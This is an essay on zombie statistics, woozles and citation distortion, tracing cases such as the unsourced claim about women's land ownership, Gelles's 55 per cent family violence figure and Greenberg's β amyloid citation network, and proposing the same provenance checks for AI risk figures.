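# Zombie statistics and citation distortion as precedents for AI risk figures

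## What zombie statistics, woozles and citation distortions are

A zombie statistic is a figure that people keep repeating after someone has shown that it is wrong or has no source. Sociologists, economists and fact-checkers have collected many examples, and they call closely related faults mythical numbers, mutant statistics or the woozle effect. Citation distortion is the wider term for references that make a claim look better supported than it is. The best-studied cases come from social policy, medicine and environmental debate. Arguments about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) also rely on much-repeated figures, and the same questions apply about who produced each number and whether that source supports the way people now use it.

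### The claim that women own under 2 per cent of the world's land

For years, development organisations have told donors and governments that women own less than 2 per cent of the world's land, or in some versions less than 1 per cent. A blog post from CGIAR, an international network of agricultural research centres, called it the statistic that campaigners for women's property rights cite most. Doss, Kovarik and colleagues (2013) tried to find its source in *Gender Inequalities in Ownership and Control of Land in Africa*. Most documents that used such figures gave no citation or copied an earlier one, and the citations that could be traced usually led to the Food and Agriculture Organization of the United Nations (FAO). Few surveys had ever recorded whether landowners were men or women, so it is unclear what data the figure could have summarised.

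Greenberg (2014), a fact-checker at PolitiFact, followed one of these trails in *Do women own 1% of the world's land?*, starting from a graphic that the anti-poverty charity Oxfam Ireland had tweeted that July. The charity pointed to two documents. One was a 2012 World Bank report, which cited a defunct web page of a UN division that no longer existed. The other was a 2013 report from UN Women and the UN's human rights office, which relied on a web page of the International Center for Research on Women. That page gave no source. When Greenberg asked the Center for one, it sent him to a 2002 FAO brochure, which had no data either. Papa Seck, a statistician at UN Women, told him that no global figures on land ownership exist.

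The number probably began as a guess. The sociologist Philip Cohen, whose work Greenberg reports, traced it to a 1978 paper from the International Labour Organization. The paper drew on some global data and "fragmentary indicators", and assumed that women earned too little to have anything left to invest. Greenberg writes that this is the origin as near as anyone can tell, and his caution is justified because neither of the trails he followed goes back as far as 1978.

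### Where the names come from

The oldest of these terms is "mythical numbers," from a 1971 essay by Max Singer. The statistician Edward Tufte put the essay first on his students' reading list for years and reprinted it in full in *The Vitality of Mythical Numbers* (Tufte 2006). Singer disputed the claim that heroin addicts in New York City stole $2 billion to $5 billion worth of property a year. The usual reasoning was that 100,000 addicts, each with a $30-a-day habit, needed about $1.1 billion a year. Because a fence pays a quarter of an item's value or less, they had to steal $4 billion to $5 billion worth of property.

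Singer checked the number by estimating how much all the city's thieves could be stealing. Shops sold about $15 billion of goods a year and lost about 2 per cent of their stock, much of it to their own staff. Attributing half the loss to shoplifters gives $150 million. If burglars broke into one in five of the city's 2.5 million households and took $200 each time, that adds $100 million. If robbers took $100 from one person in ten, that adds $80 million. (The reprint mistakenly gives $8 million, but 800,000 robberies at $100 each come to $80 million.) The total is roughly $300 million for all thieves in New York, addicted or not, and Singer's own estimate for addicts was about a quarter of a billion. He admitted that his inputs were rough too, but he thought it would be very surprising if they were wrong by a factor of ten, and the common figure was too high by about that much. A mythical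 number in his sense is one that officials, newspapers and research groups repeat without testing it against anything else they know.

Reuter (1984), in *(Continued) Vitality of Mythical Numbers*, re-examined the same estimates thirteen years later and found them no better. The assumed addict population still implied more of certain property crimes than took place. Part of Reuter's explanation was that a large constituency wanted high numbers and almost nobody had a stake in accurate ones. He gave more weight to a second reason, that hardly any policy depended on the exact number. People agreed that the drug problem was big, and government responded to that. So when someone claims that a bad figure drove a bad decision, the decision may not have depended on the figure.

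"Zombie statistic" came later. Word Spy, a website that records new words, defines it as a false or misleading figure that people keep repeating however often others refute it. The earliest use the site has found is from a 1996 dispute over how many criminal cases collapse because the police searched illegally. One side had cited a study in which as many as 30 per cent of drug arrests failed for this reason, a figure that Justice White of the US Supreme Court had also used. The other side, which had published a refutation in 1983, called it a zombie statistic. The land claim fits the term because it also survived correction. Agnes Quisumbing, one of the economists who had tried to trace it, told Greenberg that she had raised the problem at a seminar for Oxfam's American branch in April 2014, with many people joining by video. Oxfam Ireland's tweet followed in July.

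In *Telling the Truth About Damned Lies and Statistics*, the sociologist Joel Best (2001) distinguishes two ways that statistics first go wrong. Some are "born bad" because they began as guesses or dubious data. Others, which he calls mutant statistics, start out reasonable and go wrong when someone rewords them. A mutant statistic is not necessarily a zombie, since it may circulate for years before anyone notices the change.

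The woozle effect is named after a chapter of *Winnie-the-Pooh* in which Pooh and Piglet follow tracks in the snow, thinking they are hunting an animal called a woozle, and find that the footprints are their own. According to Wiktionary's *Woozle effect*, Beverly Houghton probably coined the term at a criminology conference in 1979, although psychologists had joked about woozle hunts since at least 1953. The sociologist Richard Gelles described the mechanism in 1980, using his own figure on violence in marriage as the example. An investigator reports a finding with qualifications, a second cites it without them, and later writers cite both, so that a limited result passes for a general truth. Gelles's idea is narrower than Wiktionary's definition, a public belief with no evidence behind it, because it starts with real evidence whose limits later writers leave out.

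### What a citation is supposed to do

A citation lets a writer use a result without proving it again, because it tells the reader where the proof is. The primary source is the document that reports the original data, calculation or survey, and a citation path is a chain of references leading towards it. Most readers never follow the path but assume that somebody could, and when they see the same figure in ten reports they tend to count ten pieces of evidence. The ten reports provide only one piece of evidence if they all trace back to the same survey, and none if they trace back to a dead web page.

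A citation is reliable only if a primary source exists, the source contains the claim, the claim keeps the conditions under which the source established it, and the finding has not since changed. Each of these conditions can fail separately. Researchers who study medical papers use finer categories of error, but these four faults cover most cases.

Sometimes a statistic has no source. In the early 1950s the Kefauver Committee, a US Senate inquiry into organised crime, estimated the country's annual gambling take at $20 billion. Singer quotes a staff member who said that one authority had suggested $12 billion and another $30 billion, and the committee settled on 20 as "the balance of the two". The BBC radio programme *Zombie statistics* (2019) interviewed Kathryn Moeller of Stanford University, who never found the source of a claim that development agencies often quote, that girls are much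 more likely than boys to spend their income on their households.

In other cases the source exists but contains a different claim. Oxfam Ireland's claim was about the share of the world's *land* that women own, but the World Bank report it cited has a sentence about the share of *property*, so the citation trail failed at its first step, before it reached any dead link. The UN report has a sentence about the share of *women* who own any land, which could be high in a country where many women each own a tiny plot.

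A figure from a sound source can also lose its conditions as people repeat it. The belief that one person in ten is gay goes back to Alfred Kinsey's 1948 report on American men. *"Mutant Statistics," "Stats Wars," and Other Abuses of Descriptive Statistics* (Case, 2001), a review of Best's book, explains that 10 per cent of the men in Kinsey's sample had been almost entirely homosexual for a period of at least three years between the ages of 16 and 55. Kinsey deliberately sought out gay men and former prisoners because little was known about them, and he never presented the sample as typical of the country. People later dropped the three-year period and applied the figure to the whole population, women included. The best surveys Best knew of found that 3 to 6 per cent of men, and a smaller share of women, had significant homosexual experience.

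Finally, a figure can go out of date. The Population Reference Bureau (PRB), a research organisation in Washington, gives the example of the 300,000 child soldiers said to be fighting around the world. When *The Washington Post*'s fact-checker looked into the estimate, it was about twenty years old. It was presented as a best guess from the start, but even a careful count would be unreliable after two decades of wars beginning and ending.

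Real cases often combine these faults. *Zombie Statistics*, an editorial in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, has little sympathy for the campaigns it discusses. It traces a claim that 300,000 American children a year are at risk of commercial sexual exploitation. *The New York Times* attributed the number to the Department of Justice. Fox News raised it to 400,000 and attributed it to the Department of Health and Human Services. According to the editorial, both figures come from one paper that used decades-old data and whose lead researcher no longer stands by its conclusions.

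Accurately citing poor evidence is a separate problem. The statistic that Americans use 500 million plastic straws a day can be traced to a telephone survey by a nine-year-old boy. A reader who checked the survey would find that it was cited accurately, but would still have to judge whether to believe the figure.

### Unsupported and false

If a number has no source, nobody has given a good reason to believe it, but it may still be right. The land claim, for example, is false on some readings and possibly true on others.

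*Women in agriculture*, a 2018 article by Doss, Meinzen-Dick and colleagues, compiles survey data for ten countries in Africa and Asia. The lowest share of households' agricultural land that women held in their own names was 4 per cent, in Nigeria, so the 2 per cent claim is wrong on this measure. (The rows for Vietnam and Timor-Leste show women holding far more than men, contrary to the article's finding across both continents. The columns may be the wrong way round, but swapping them would still leave Nigeria lowest.) But the article concedes that if ownership means having one's name on a formal title, women might well own only 1 or 2 per cent of land, and men would then also own only a small fraction.

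The denominator matters as well, because household farmland is a small part of "the world's land". allAfrica (2026) reported on a stocktake of land tenure by the FAO and two partners, which found that states legally own more than 64 per cent of all land and that private individuals and corporations own about 18 per cent. If women held a tenth of that 18 per cent, a figure chosen purely for illustration, they would own 1.8 per cent of the world's land, and the old slogan would be literally correct. Men and companies together would own about 16 per cent. Most readers infer from the slogan that men own the other 98 per cent, which cannot be correct when states own more than 64 per cent.

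The inequality is still real. Greenberg quotes averages for ten African countries compiled by Cheryl Doss, an economist who worked on both land studies. They show that 12 per cent of women and 31 per cent of men report owning land individually, while 39 per cent of women and 48 per cent of men report owning it individually or jointly. Campaigners could have cited data on this gap but used the unsupported number instead. Doss thinks this damages their credibility and leaves them unable to measure progress. She and her colleagues also suggested in 2013 that programmes in countries where women own 10 per cent of the land might lose out to programmes elsewhere that claim a lower, unsubstantiated share.

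A properly sourced figure can also make an unsourced one seem better supported than it is. In September 2026 *Only two per cent of women own land alone or jointly*, a story from the news agency IANS, reported a Pakistani study in which about 2 per cent of ever-married women aged 15 to 49 owned any land. The study doesn't confirm the global claim, though it could easily be cited that way, because it gives the share of women who own land in one country. Even the headline leaves out the age range and the restriction to women who have married.

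Provenance tracing, which means following a figure back through its references to the primary source, can show that a claim is unsupported. Singer's method of bounding a number with other numbers needs no references and can show that a claim is false. Case repeats Best's example of the assertion that anorexia kills 150,000 American women a year. Anorexia mainly affects young women, and about 55,500 American women between 15 and 44 die each year from all causes, so the figure is impossible. Best also warns against the opposite error of treating every number as false, because some statistics are good and it is hard to discuss a social problem sensibly without them.

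### Figures about the risks of AI

Four kinds of number count as AI risk figures. Survey results are the share of respondents, often AI researchers, who chose some answer, or the median of their answers. An elicited probability is a number that one person states when asked, such as the chance that AI will cause human extinction. It does not come from counting past events, so a faithful citation of it establishes only what that person believes. Measured harms are observed or calculated quantities, such as the electricity a system uses or the share of cyberattacks that involve AI. Rates in safety tests are the proportion of trials in which a model did something dangerous, and they depend heavily on the scenario that testers built. People who worry about AI and people who think the worry is overblown both quote all four kinds.

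These figures are worth checking because legislators, companies and journalists use them to argue for more or less control over AI, and few people in their audiences can observe the underlying quantities themselves. A wrong figure can shift decisions toward more control or less, and once people learn it is wrong, they may also dismiss sound evidence for the same position.

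## Two social statistics that changed in the retelling: child gun deaths and family violence

In its 1994 yearbook, the Children's Defense Fund, an American advocacy group, wrote, "The number of American children killed each year by guns has doubled since 1950." In a 1995 journal article, this became "Every year since 1950, the number of American children gunned down has doubled." The Fund was comparing one annual total with another, so its "each year" goes with "killed". The article's "every year" goes with "doubled", which turns one doubling in 44 years into 45 doublings in a row.

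Best came across the second version in the opening line of a dissertation prospectus. He was on the student's committee and assumed the student had miscopied it, but when he checked the journal, he found exactly those words. He then wrote to the article's author, who named the Fund's yearbook as the source. Best thinks the second version may be the worst social statistic ever.

A quantity that doubles annually from a starting value N reaches N × 2^k after k years, and 1995 is 45 years after 1950. Best sets N at one death, the lowest possible start. Since 2^45 is 35,184,372,088,832, about 35 trillion American children would have died by gunfire in 1995 alone. The series becomes absurd long before that:

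| Year | Doublings | Implied child gun deaths that year | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1965 | 15 | 32,768 | The FBI identified 9,960 criminal homicides, with victims of all ages |
| 1980 | 30 | 1.07 billion | More than four times the US population |
| 1987 | 37 | 137 billion | More than the 110 billion people estimated ever to have lived |
| 1995 | 45 | 35 trillion | About 320 times everyone who has ever lived |

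If deaths had doubled every year to reach 10,000 in 1995, a made-up but less absurd total, there would have been less than a billionth of a death in 1950.

The Fund's original claim was possible but weaker than it sounded. The US population grew by about 73 per cent over the same period. If the number of children grew at the same rate, a doubling of deaths would mean a rise of about 16 per cent in deaths per child (2 ÷ 1.73 = 1.16). Best also asks what the Fund had counted. Some of its statistics on violence included everyone under 25, and counts of gun deaths often include suicides and accidents. The article also changed this part of the claim, probably unintentionally, by replacing "killed by guns" with "gunned down", which suggests murder.

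### How a number mutates

Nobody in this story seems to have lied. The article's author meant to repeat the Fund's claim, a journal editor accepted the new sentence, and a graduate student copied it with a proper footnote. Best argues that people treat a mutant statistic like any other and mostly accept it. He blames this partly on innumeracy, the mathematician John Allen Paulos's word for discomfort with basic ideas about numbers, and partly on awestruck readers, who know they don't fully understand statistics and revere them instead of asking questions. In *Lies, Calculations and Constructions*, Best (2005) adds that talk of "lying with statistics" misses much of the problem, since sincere advocates who are bad with numbers often spread false statistics.

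Best does not rule out bad faith. *Beware of Statistics* (Dini, 2003), a column in a trade magazine for metal finishers, quotes a passage on deliberate manipulation from his book. Best accepts that advocates can honestly choose the numbers that suit them if they make the choice plain, but he becomes suspicious when they hide it.

Rewording can also change what a number counts. The impossible claim that anorexia kills 150,000 American women a year started this way. Dini quotes Best as saying that activists had estimated that 150,000 women had anorexia, and that at some point people began giving the number as deaths. Recorded deaths number about 70 a year, so the reworded claim inflated the toll roughly two-thousandfold. After that, each repetition in a book, newspaper column or talk show gave the next person a new source to cite.

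Mutant statistics are also used to calculate other statistics. Case describes a claim that a third of all teenage suicides in the United States, about 1,500 a year, involve gay or lesbian adolescents. According to Best, someone derived it from the misread Kinsey figure of 10 per cent, a second doubtful fraction and an arithmetic mistake. Using more credible assumptions, Best estimated about 6 per cent. Anyone who read only the last document in that chain would have seen a calculation and might well have trusted it.

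Simple arithmetic rules out 35 trillion deaths. It helps much less when people repeat a number correctly but drop the conditions attached to it, because the new claim may sound reasonable.

### Fifty-five per cent of eighty families

Richard Gelles published *The Violent Home* in 1974, when researchers had barely begun to study violence between husbands and wives. He interviewed members of 80 families in New Hampshire. Half came from the files of a social service agency and the police, because he needed to talk to couples who were likely to have been violent, and the other half were their neighbours. In 44 of the 80 families (55 per cent), there had been at least one violent incident between the spouses. Gelles presented this as a finding about the people he interviewed, a small sample that did not represent American families.

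The way Gelles chose his 80 families was a bigger problem than the size of the sample. If he had picked them at random and got 55 per cent, the usual margin of error would have been about 11 points, and he could still have put the national figure between 44 and 66 per cent. But he had looked for violent households. That was a sensible way to learn how marital violence happens, but it made the percentage depend on his mix of families. With more neighbours and fewer names from police files, he would almost certainly have got a lower number.

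Murray Straus, a sociologist at the University of New Hampshire, wrote the foreword to Gelles's book, so he was in a position to know all this. Yet in a 1974 publication he cited the result without the qualifications, as if it held for a large sample. Three years later, Roger Langley and Richard Levy cited both Gelles and Straus in *Wife Beating: The Silent Crisis*, so readers saw references to two researchers for a single set of interviews.

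Beverly Houghton spoke of a "woozle effect" in November 1979, on a panel about research on the abuse of women. She argued that people were coming to believe in a typical "batterer" when there was hardly any research on such men and much of the picture came from the popular press. Gelles gave a narrower version in 1980, in a review of the decade's research on family violence. He used the 55 per cent figure as his example and named Straus, by then a close collaborator, as the investigator who had left out the qualifications. That same year, a medical journal printed a letter about painkillers and addiction in hospital patients, and later writers cited it without its conditions too.

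### What the national survey found

By then Straus, Gelles and their colleague Suzanne Steinmetz had much better data. *Wife Beating*, a paper Straus wrote in the late 1970s, reports the main results of their national survey, which covered 1975. They selected a probability sample of 2,143 couples who lived together, married or not, so chance rather than their own judgement decided who was included. They interviewed one partner in each couple, the man in about half the cases and the woman in the rest. They asked about eight acts, from throwing something at a partner to using a knife or gun, both in the previous twelve months and over the whole relationship.

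In 28 per cent of couples there had been at least one violent act at some time. This is about half of Gelles's 55 per cent, and the two figures are comparable because both count any violence over the whole relationship. For a simple random sample of this size the margin of error would be about two points, so chance cannot explain the gap. Within the single year, 12.1 per cent of husbands and 11.6 per cent of wives had been violent. When Straus counted only acts with a high risk of serious injury, such as kicking, punching, beating up or using a weapon, the share for husbands was 3.8 per cent. Applied to about 47 million American couples, that share gives roughly 1.78 million beaten wives a year.

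The survey confirmed the general point people had taken from Gelles's book, that violence was common among ordinary couples and not only among those known to the police, but it did not confirm the 55 per cent figure.

Straus nonetheless argued that the true share of violent marriages was "closer to 50 or 60 percent" than to 28. He gave good reasons to think the survey had missed a lot. Some people see a slap as too ordinary to remember, and others are too ashamed to admit to a beating. The survey also asked only about current relationships, so it left out many marriages that violence had already ended. These are reasons to believe the rate was higher than 28 percent, but they don't show how much higher. Straus based the size of his correction partly on "informal evidence" and partly on the higher rates in his group's pilot studies, which he says elsewhere in the paper included Gelles's 1974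 study.

This is a little circular. Straus believed that people had been more open in the pilot studies, and he may have been right, since a long interview can bring out things that a mass survey does not. But Gelles had also recruited half of his families from agency and police files, which raised his rate regardless of candour. The true rate may be near 55 per cent, but his sample of 80 families doesn't show that.

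Meanwhile, the figures were being reported less accurately. *Battered Women*, a paper that Chegwidden, Felt and Miller first gave at a conference in Nova Scotia in March 1979 and later revised, put violence between adults at "as high as 50% of all families". They wrote that Gelles had found, from a random sample of West Coast families, that over 30 per cent of American families were violent at least once a year. Gelles had in fact studied families on the other side of the country, and he had not chosen them at random. The yearly figure was also higher than the 28 per cent that the national survey found over whole relationships.

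Chegwidden and colleagues' source for the 50 per cent figure was a speech Straus gave in Vancouver in 1978 about the national survey. They wrote that, depending on the definition of violence, as many as half of families might experience it at least once a year. If Straus told his audience what he had written in *Wife Beating*, Chegwidden and colleagues mistook his guess about whole marriages for a survey result about a single year. They warned that the evidence was incomplete and hard to collect, but a careful reader of their paper would still have thought that two sizeable American surveys, one of them random and already finished, pointed to the same answer.

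### Gelles's review of partner-violence "facts"

Gelles (2007) returned to the subject in *The Politics of Research*, checking nine "factoids" about violence against women that campaigners, police websites and expert witnesses often repeated. He judged only two accurate or probably accurate.

Two of the others came from his own survey. One was the claim, attributed to the FBI, that a man beats a woman every 15 seconds in the United States. The FBI does not collect data on domestic violence. It had once published the estimate, but had taken it from the book in which Straus, Gelles and Steinmetz reported their results. The book's rounded estimate of two million victims a year works out to about one every 16 seconds, since a year has 31.5 million seconds.

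Other versions of the slogan give nine seconds and cite a 1993 study for the Commonwealth Fund, a health foundation, which counted pushing, shoving and slapping as abuse as well as attacks likely to injure. Broadening the definition also shortens the interval in the 1975 survey, from one victim every 18 seconds for severe violence by husbands to one every five or six seconds for any violence. All these intervals are based on the number of women abused, not the number of beatings. Husbands in the severe group had attacked their wives an average of eight times that year, so "a woman is beaten every 15 seconds", taken literally, would understate how often beatings happened.

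The second statement was that four million women are beaten each year. Straus, Gelles and Steinmetz had estimated two million, and speculated that the number could be as high as four million if they had included former husbands and boyfriends and everybody had told the truth. Later writers presented the speculative upper figure as a count. Gelles wrote in 2007 that no study with a representative sample and a measure of severe violence had ever found more than two million.

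The claim that domestic violence is the leading cause of injury to American women aged 15 to 44, ahead of car accidents, muggings and rapes combined, is a woozle in Gelles's sense. People attributed it to the Surgeon General or the Centers for Disease Control (CDC). Gelles traced it to a fairly small survey in one emergency room by Evan Stark and Ann Flitcraft, who wrote that domestic violence *may* be a more common reason for emergency visits than the other three causes combined. They passed the claim to the CDC, which put it in material for the Surgeon General. Linda Saltzman of the CDC later told every journalist who called that the agency did not regard the claim as its own or as reputable.

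Gelles could find no source for some of the statements. Campaigners said that the March of Dimes, a charity for the health of mothers and babies, had named battering during pregnancy as the leading cause of birth defects, but the charity said it knew of no such study. He also found no data for the claim that 63 per cent of young men in prison for homicide had killed their mother's abuser. Other statements were wrong, such as the claim that women who kill their partners receive longer sentences than men who do. A 1994 Department of Justice report gave average sentences of 6.2 years for wives and 17.5 for husbands, though these averages don't compare similar killings and so can't show whether the courts treat women fairly.

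The two statements that passed still need qualification. The country probably does have nearly three times as many animal shelters as shelters for battered women, but Gelles knew of nobody who had done an exact count. Violence against women does occur in every income and racial group, but it is more common in poor households, in minority households and among people aged 18 to 30, which the slogan tends to hide.

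Gelles then turned to newer beliefs about how to respond to violence. One was that abuse always escalates. This is true of women who seek refuge in shelters, since escalation is often what drove them there, but in samples of the general population some violent partners stop. People had made a similar error with his 80 families in 1974. Another belief was that arresting violent men prevents further attacks. An experiment in Minneapolis published in 1984 supported this, with repeat violence in 10 per cent of households after an arrest and 24 per cent after police separated the couple. When other researchers repeated the experiment elsewhere, arrest worked no better overall than separation or counselling, and unemployed men who were arrested were more violent afterwards than those who were not. People had cited the Minneapolis result correctly, but the evidence later changed.

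### Who uses the corrections

All nine statements came from the campaign against domestic violence, and Gelles did not compile a similar list of its opponents' claims. Someone who wants to spend less on shelters or is defending an accused husband can therefore quote his review as though it had shown that the problem is small. An Oregon legislative committee had a copy of the review in its files in 2018. Gelles describes himself as an advocate as well as a researcher, and he testified in a class action over whether child welfare workers were wrongly taking children from battered mothers. In the review he says that no social science evidence justified judges intervening in the city's child welfare system.

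None of this affects whether a particular correction is right. Whether the March of Dimes knew of such a study doesn't depend on who asks. Best also points out that bad statistics come from the left and the right, from corporations and government agencies, and from advocates for the poor. Gelles also kept facts that don't suit the other side, such as that intimate partners killed 1,202 women and 388 men in 2002.

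Which claims get checked still matters, as one of Gelles's own claims shows. He writes that women start violence against their partners about as often as men do, citing later work by Straus, whose 1975 survey had already found nearly equal rates of violence by husbands and wives. But in *Wife Beating*, Straus had listed seven reasons not to conclude from those rates that husbands and wives were equally at risk. Among them, husbands' violence was more often under-reported, and husbands were more likely to use the most dangerous forms and, because they were stronger, to cause injury. The survey also could not show how many wives had been hitting back, and many wives could not afford to leave. Straus concluded that policy should put wives first. Gelles keeps the point about injuries but leaves out most of the rest. Anyone who quotes the equal rates without qualification creates a new woozle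 that favours the other side.

Gelles hoped that the courts would come to rely on social science alone, with a "firewall" to keep out advocacy statistics. Such a firewall might have stopped the March of Dimes claim. It would have done less to stop the 55 per cent figure, because a sociologist who knew the study well was the first to cite it without its conditions. It would also have done less to stop the emergency-room claim, which the researchers themselves gave to the CDC.

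## How a claim about muscle disease became accepted through citation

In *How citation distortions create unfounded authority* (2009), Steven Greenberg followed one claim through every article he could find that repeated it, whereas Gelles checked the origins of nine. Greenberg is a neurologist at Harvard Medical School, not the PolitiFact fact-checker with the same surname. The claim was that muscle fibres in patients with inclusion body myositis produce β amyloid, the protein that accumulates in the brain in Alzheimer's disease, and that it injures the fibres. Inclusion body myositis is a slowly worsening muscle disease that mostly affects people over 50, weakens the thighs and the grip, and has no proven treatment.

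*Amyloid deposits and inflammatory infiltrates in sporadic inclusion body myositis*, a 2015 review, traces the claim to 1991, when Mendell and colleagues saw amyloid deposits in patients' muscle. Askanas and colleagues then found that antibodies against β amyloid bound to the deposits. By the time Greenberg wrote about the claim, at least 200 journal articles had called it likely or established, and it was influencing research and treatment trials.

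### From statements to a network

Greenberg searched PubMed, an index of medical articles, for English-language papers that might mention muscle disease together with β amyloid, its precursor protein or the RNA that encodes the precursor. He looked through the 766 results for statements on whether these molecules are abnormally and specifically present in the muscle fibres of patients with inclusion body myositis. His final set was 242 papers dating up to October 2007, from which he copied the statements and their references.

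He then sorted the papers into four groups: those with primary data, meaning experiments on patients' muscle that bore on the claim; reviews of myositis; "models", which reported experiments on cell cultures or animals; and everything else. He marked each citation as supportive, neutral or critical according to the statement it was attached to. He drew the papers as points and the citations as arrows, and called the result a claim-specific citation network. Unlike an ordinary citation count, it includes only citations about the one claim. Of the 675 citations in the network, 636 were supportive, 18 neutral and 21 critical.

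To find the most authoritative papers, Greenberg borrowed a method that the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg devised for web pages. A paper scores highly as an "authority" if good "hubs" cite it, and a paper is a good hub if it cites many authorities. A computer repeats the calculation until the scores settle. The ten highest-scoring papers all treated the claim as true. Four had primary data, five described models and one was a review, so six of the ten had no data on whether patients' muscle contains β amyloid. Greenberg reads these scores as a measure of what the research community believed, but that is an assumption, since the calculation uses only the pattern of references and some people cite papers they doubt.

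### Counting paths

Suppose one paper reports an experiment, a review cites it, and five later papers cite the review. Each of these six citations is a citation path of one step. There are also five paths of two steps, one from each later paper through the review to the experiment, so six citations and one dataset produce 11 paths. If the five papers had cited the experiment directly instead of the review, there would have been six citations and six paths.

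Citation paths multiply much faster when reviews cite earlier reviews. If ten reviews are written one after another, and each cites the same data paper and every earlier review, they produce 55 citations and 2,036 paths. An eleventh review written the same way adds 11 citations and roughly doubles the paths, to 4,083, without adding any data.

Similarly, between 1996 and 2007 the number of supportive citations for the β amyloid claim grew sevenfold, while the number of supportive citation paths grew 777-fold, to 220,553. There were 28 critical paths. Repeated reviews of a sound claim also produce many paths, so a large number of them doesn't show that a claim is wrong. It does show how far apparent support can outgrow the experiments, which is why it's important to check which experiments the paths lead to.

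### Citation bias

Ten papers in the network had primary data. The four that supported the claim all came from one laboratory, and two of them probably reported mostly the same data without citing each other. Greenberg found serious technical weaknesses in the four papers. They had no counts of affected muscle fibres, and their reagents could not reliably distinguish β amyloid from its precursor.

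The other six papers weakened or contradicted the claim. Three came from independent laboratories, which had examined 35 patients in total. They found no affected fibres in 28 patients and five or fewer in each of the other seven, although a typical biopsy section contains thousands of fibres. Two more came from the laboratory that produced the four supportive papers. Its researchers had found the precursor and its transcript in regenerating muscle fibres in every other muscle disease they examined, which suggests that the molecules may accompany repair in general. One of these two papers also reported that macrophages, immune cells that invade the muscle, were making all three molecules, so the fibres might not be the source.

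Citation bias means citing the papers that support a claim and neglecting those that weaken it. Of 214 citations to the ten data papers, 94 per cent went to the four supportive ones and 6 per cent to the six critical ones, an average of about 50 citations for each supportive paper and two for each critical paper. Two of the critical papers came from the same famous laboratory as supportive ones, so loyalty to that laboratory can't explain the gap. Its members cited other primary data on β amyloid 104 times but never cited their own finding about macrophages.

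Many other authors may not have known about the critical papers, since no review article mentioned them. Greenberg also points out that researchers who find a negative result have little to write about afterwards. He found only one case in which researchers cited their own negative finding again. No one had published a rebuttal of the critical data, so a newcomer would have found no sign of disagreement.

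The same bias helped to justify the animal and cell experiments. In 17 papers, researchers made cells or animals overproduce the precursor and presented the result as a model of the disease. They needed evidence that patients' muscle overproduces it too, and 31 of their 32 citations to primary data went to the four supportive papers. In one model paper, researchers wrote that transcript levels were "selectively enhanced" in patients, without citing the paper in which the same laboratory had found the transcript in all the other muscle diseases it examined. If that finding is right, the animals are no more a model of inclusion body myositis than of any other disease in which muscle regenerates. Other writers then cited the models as evidence for the original claim, which made the argument circular.

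### Amplification

Amplification is the growth of citation support for a claim through papers that contain no data on it. In Greenberg's network, a single review carried 139,391 citation paths, 63 per cent of the total, compared with about 2 per cent for a randomly chosen paper. Four reviews by one research group together carried 95 per cent, against 8 per cent for four papers picked at random. Greenberg likens these reviews to a lens, because they gathered citations from many later papers and focused them on the supportive data.

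Authors can have good reasons to cite a review. Reviews give an overview of a field, and many journals limit the number of references, as *Selective citation in the literature on swimming in chlorinated water* notes in its study of a disputed health claim. In Greenberg's account, amplification begins when a writer supports an experimental result by citing a review instead of the paper that reported it. If authors cited only primary data for such results, there would be very little amplification. In the β amyloid papers, the rest of the field adopted the reviews' choice of experiments, so an omission by a few reviewers had much the same effect as an omission by the whole field.

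### Altered meanings and missing sources

Citation diversion means citing a source but changing its meaning. One of the critical papers reported on five patients. Three had neither β amyloid nor its precursor in their muscle, and the other two had them in only a few fibres. Three later papers cited these results as confirming the claim. One stated that the precursor accumulates in fibres containing vacuoles (small cavities), although three of the patients had such fibres without the precursor. Over the next ten years these three citations grew into 7,848 supportive citation paths, about 3.6 per cent of the total. Greenberg allows that whether a few fibres in two patients confirm the claim is "perhaps open to interpretation", but he thinks the later authors at least exaggerated.

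Transmutation, the turning of a hypothesis, range or estimate into a fact through citation alone, affected a narrower claim. Several researchers had suggested that β amyloid builds up *before* the other abnormalities appear. The order matters because β amyloid could cause those abnormalities only if it came first. Greenberg found the idea in 27 papers, stated as a hypothesis, a likelihood or a fact, with 37 supporting citations. One paper said, without a new experiment, that the deposits precede the vacuoles, and cited a study that had proposed only that they "may represent early changes".

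Nine of the 37 citations (24 per cent) were dead ends, meaning the cited paper did not address the order of events. That rate may be fairly ordinary. Ngatuvai, Autrey and colleagues (2021), in *Significance and implications of accurate and proper citations in clinical research studies*, put the share of inaccurate citations in biomedical literature at roughly 20 to 26 per cent, though their figure covers every kind of error. *Micropublications*, a paper on how to record scientific claims in a form computers can process, redraws this part of Greenberg's network and reaches his conclusion that the founding papers lack the data a reader would expect. An article in *The Lancet Neurology*, a leading journal, nonetheless stated the order of events as fact with no support.

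Greenberg describes two other ways in which claims entered the literature as fact. One, which he calls back-door invention, is citing conference abstracts as though they were full articles, so that readers assume reviewers have seen the methods and data. Seven papers did this with 12 abstracts. One reference list gave pages "333-334" of a journal instead of pages A333-4 of a supplement. The other is title invention, in which a paper's title reports an experimental result that the paper does not contain. Greenberg does not try to settle whether the authors acted deliberately or carelessly.

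### Grant proposals

Greenberg next asked whether researchers had used the same references to win funding. Under the Freedom of Information Act, he requested 27 proposals that the US National Institutes of Health had funded, and the agency released nine. Eight of the nine contained citation bias or some form of invention. Of their 23 citations to primary data, 20 were to supportive papers, one was to critical content, and two were diversions. In one proposal, applicants wrote that β amyloid's precursor builds up early in the disease, "justifying our focused investigation". They cited two papers, one that offered this as a hypothesis and another that called it likely based on the first.

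The eight-in-nine figure doesn't show how common such faults are in grant proposals generally, because the nine seemed to be the proposals closest to the β amyloid claim. Greenberg also had no rejected proposals to compare them with, so he can't show that the references helped anyone get funded. But he gives a reason to expect that they would. The agency wants a strong hypothesis based on current literature, and an applicant can easily supply one by repeating what the literature already accepts. Repeating the accepted claim may therefore be sensible for each researcher even if the field ends up worse informed. Greenberg suggests that the whole belief may have been an information cascade, in which people follow others' choices and set their own evidence aside.

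### Removing the bias by computer

To test how much the bias mattered, Greenberg simulated a network in which papers that made supportive statements cited critical papers of equivalent content, available at the time, as well as the supportive ones. When he recalculated the authority scores, five of the six neglected data papers ranked among the authorities alongside the supportive papers. He concluded that the claim's authority had come from the bias, and that without it, belief that the claim was true would have been balanced by belief that it was false.

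The first conclusion is fair, but the simulation was likely to produce something like it, because the scores depend on citations and he had given the critical papers many more of them. The simulation shows that the reviews and data papers did not get their ranking by being weighed against the contrary evidence. It can't show what researchers would have believed if they had read that evidence, since some might have judged the supportive experiments better and others might have dropped the claim.

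### Greenberg's part in the dispute

Greenberg acknowledges that he studied belief in the claim and did no experiments to test whether it was true. He also notes that classifying citations requires interpreting prose, which reasonable people can read differently.

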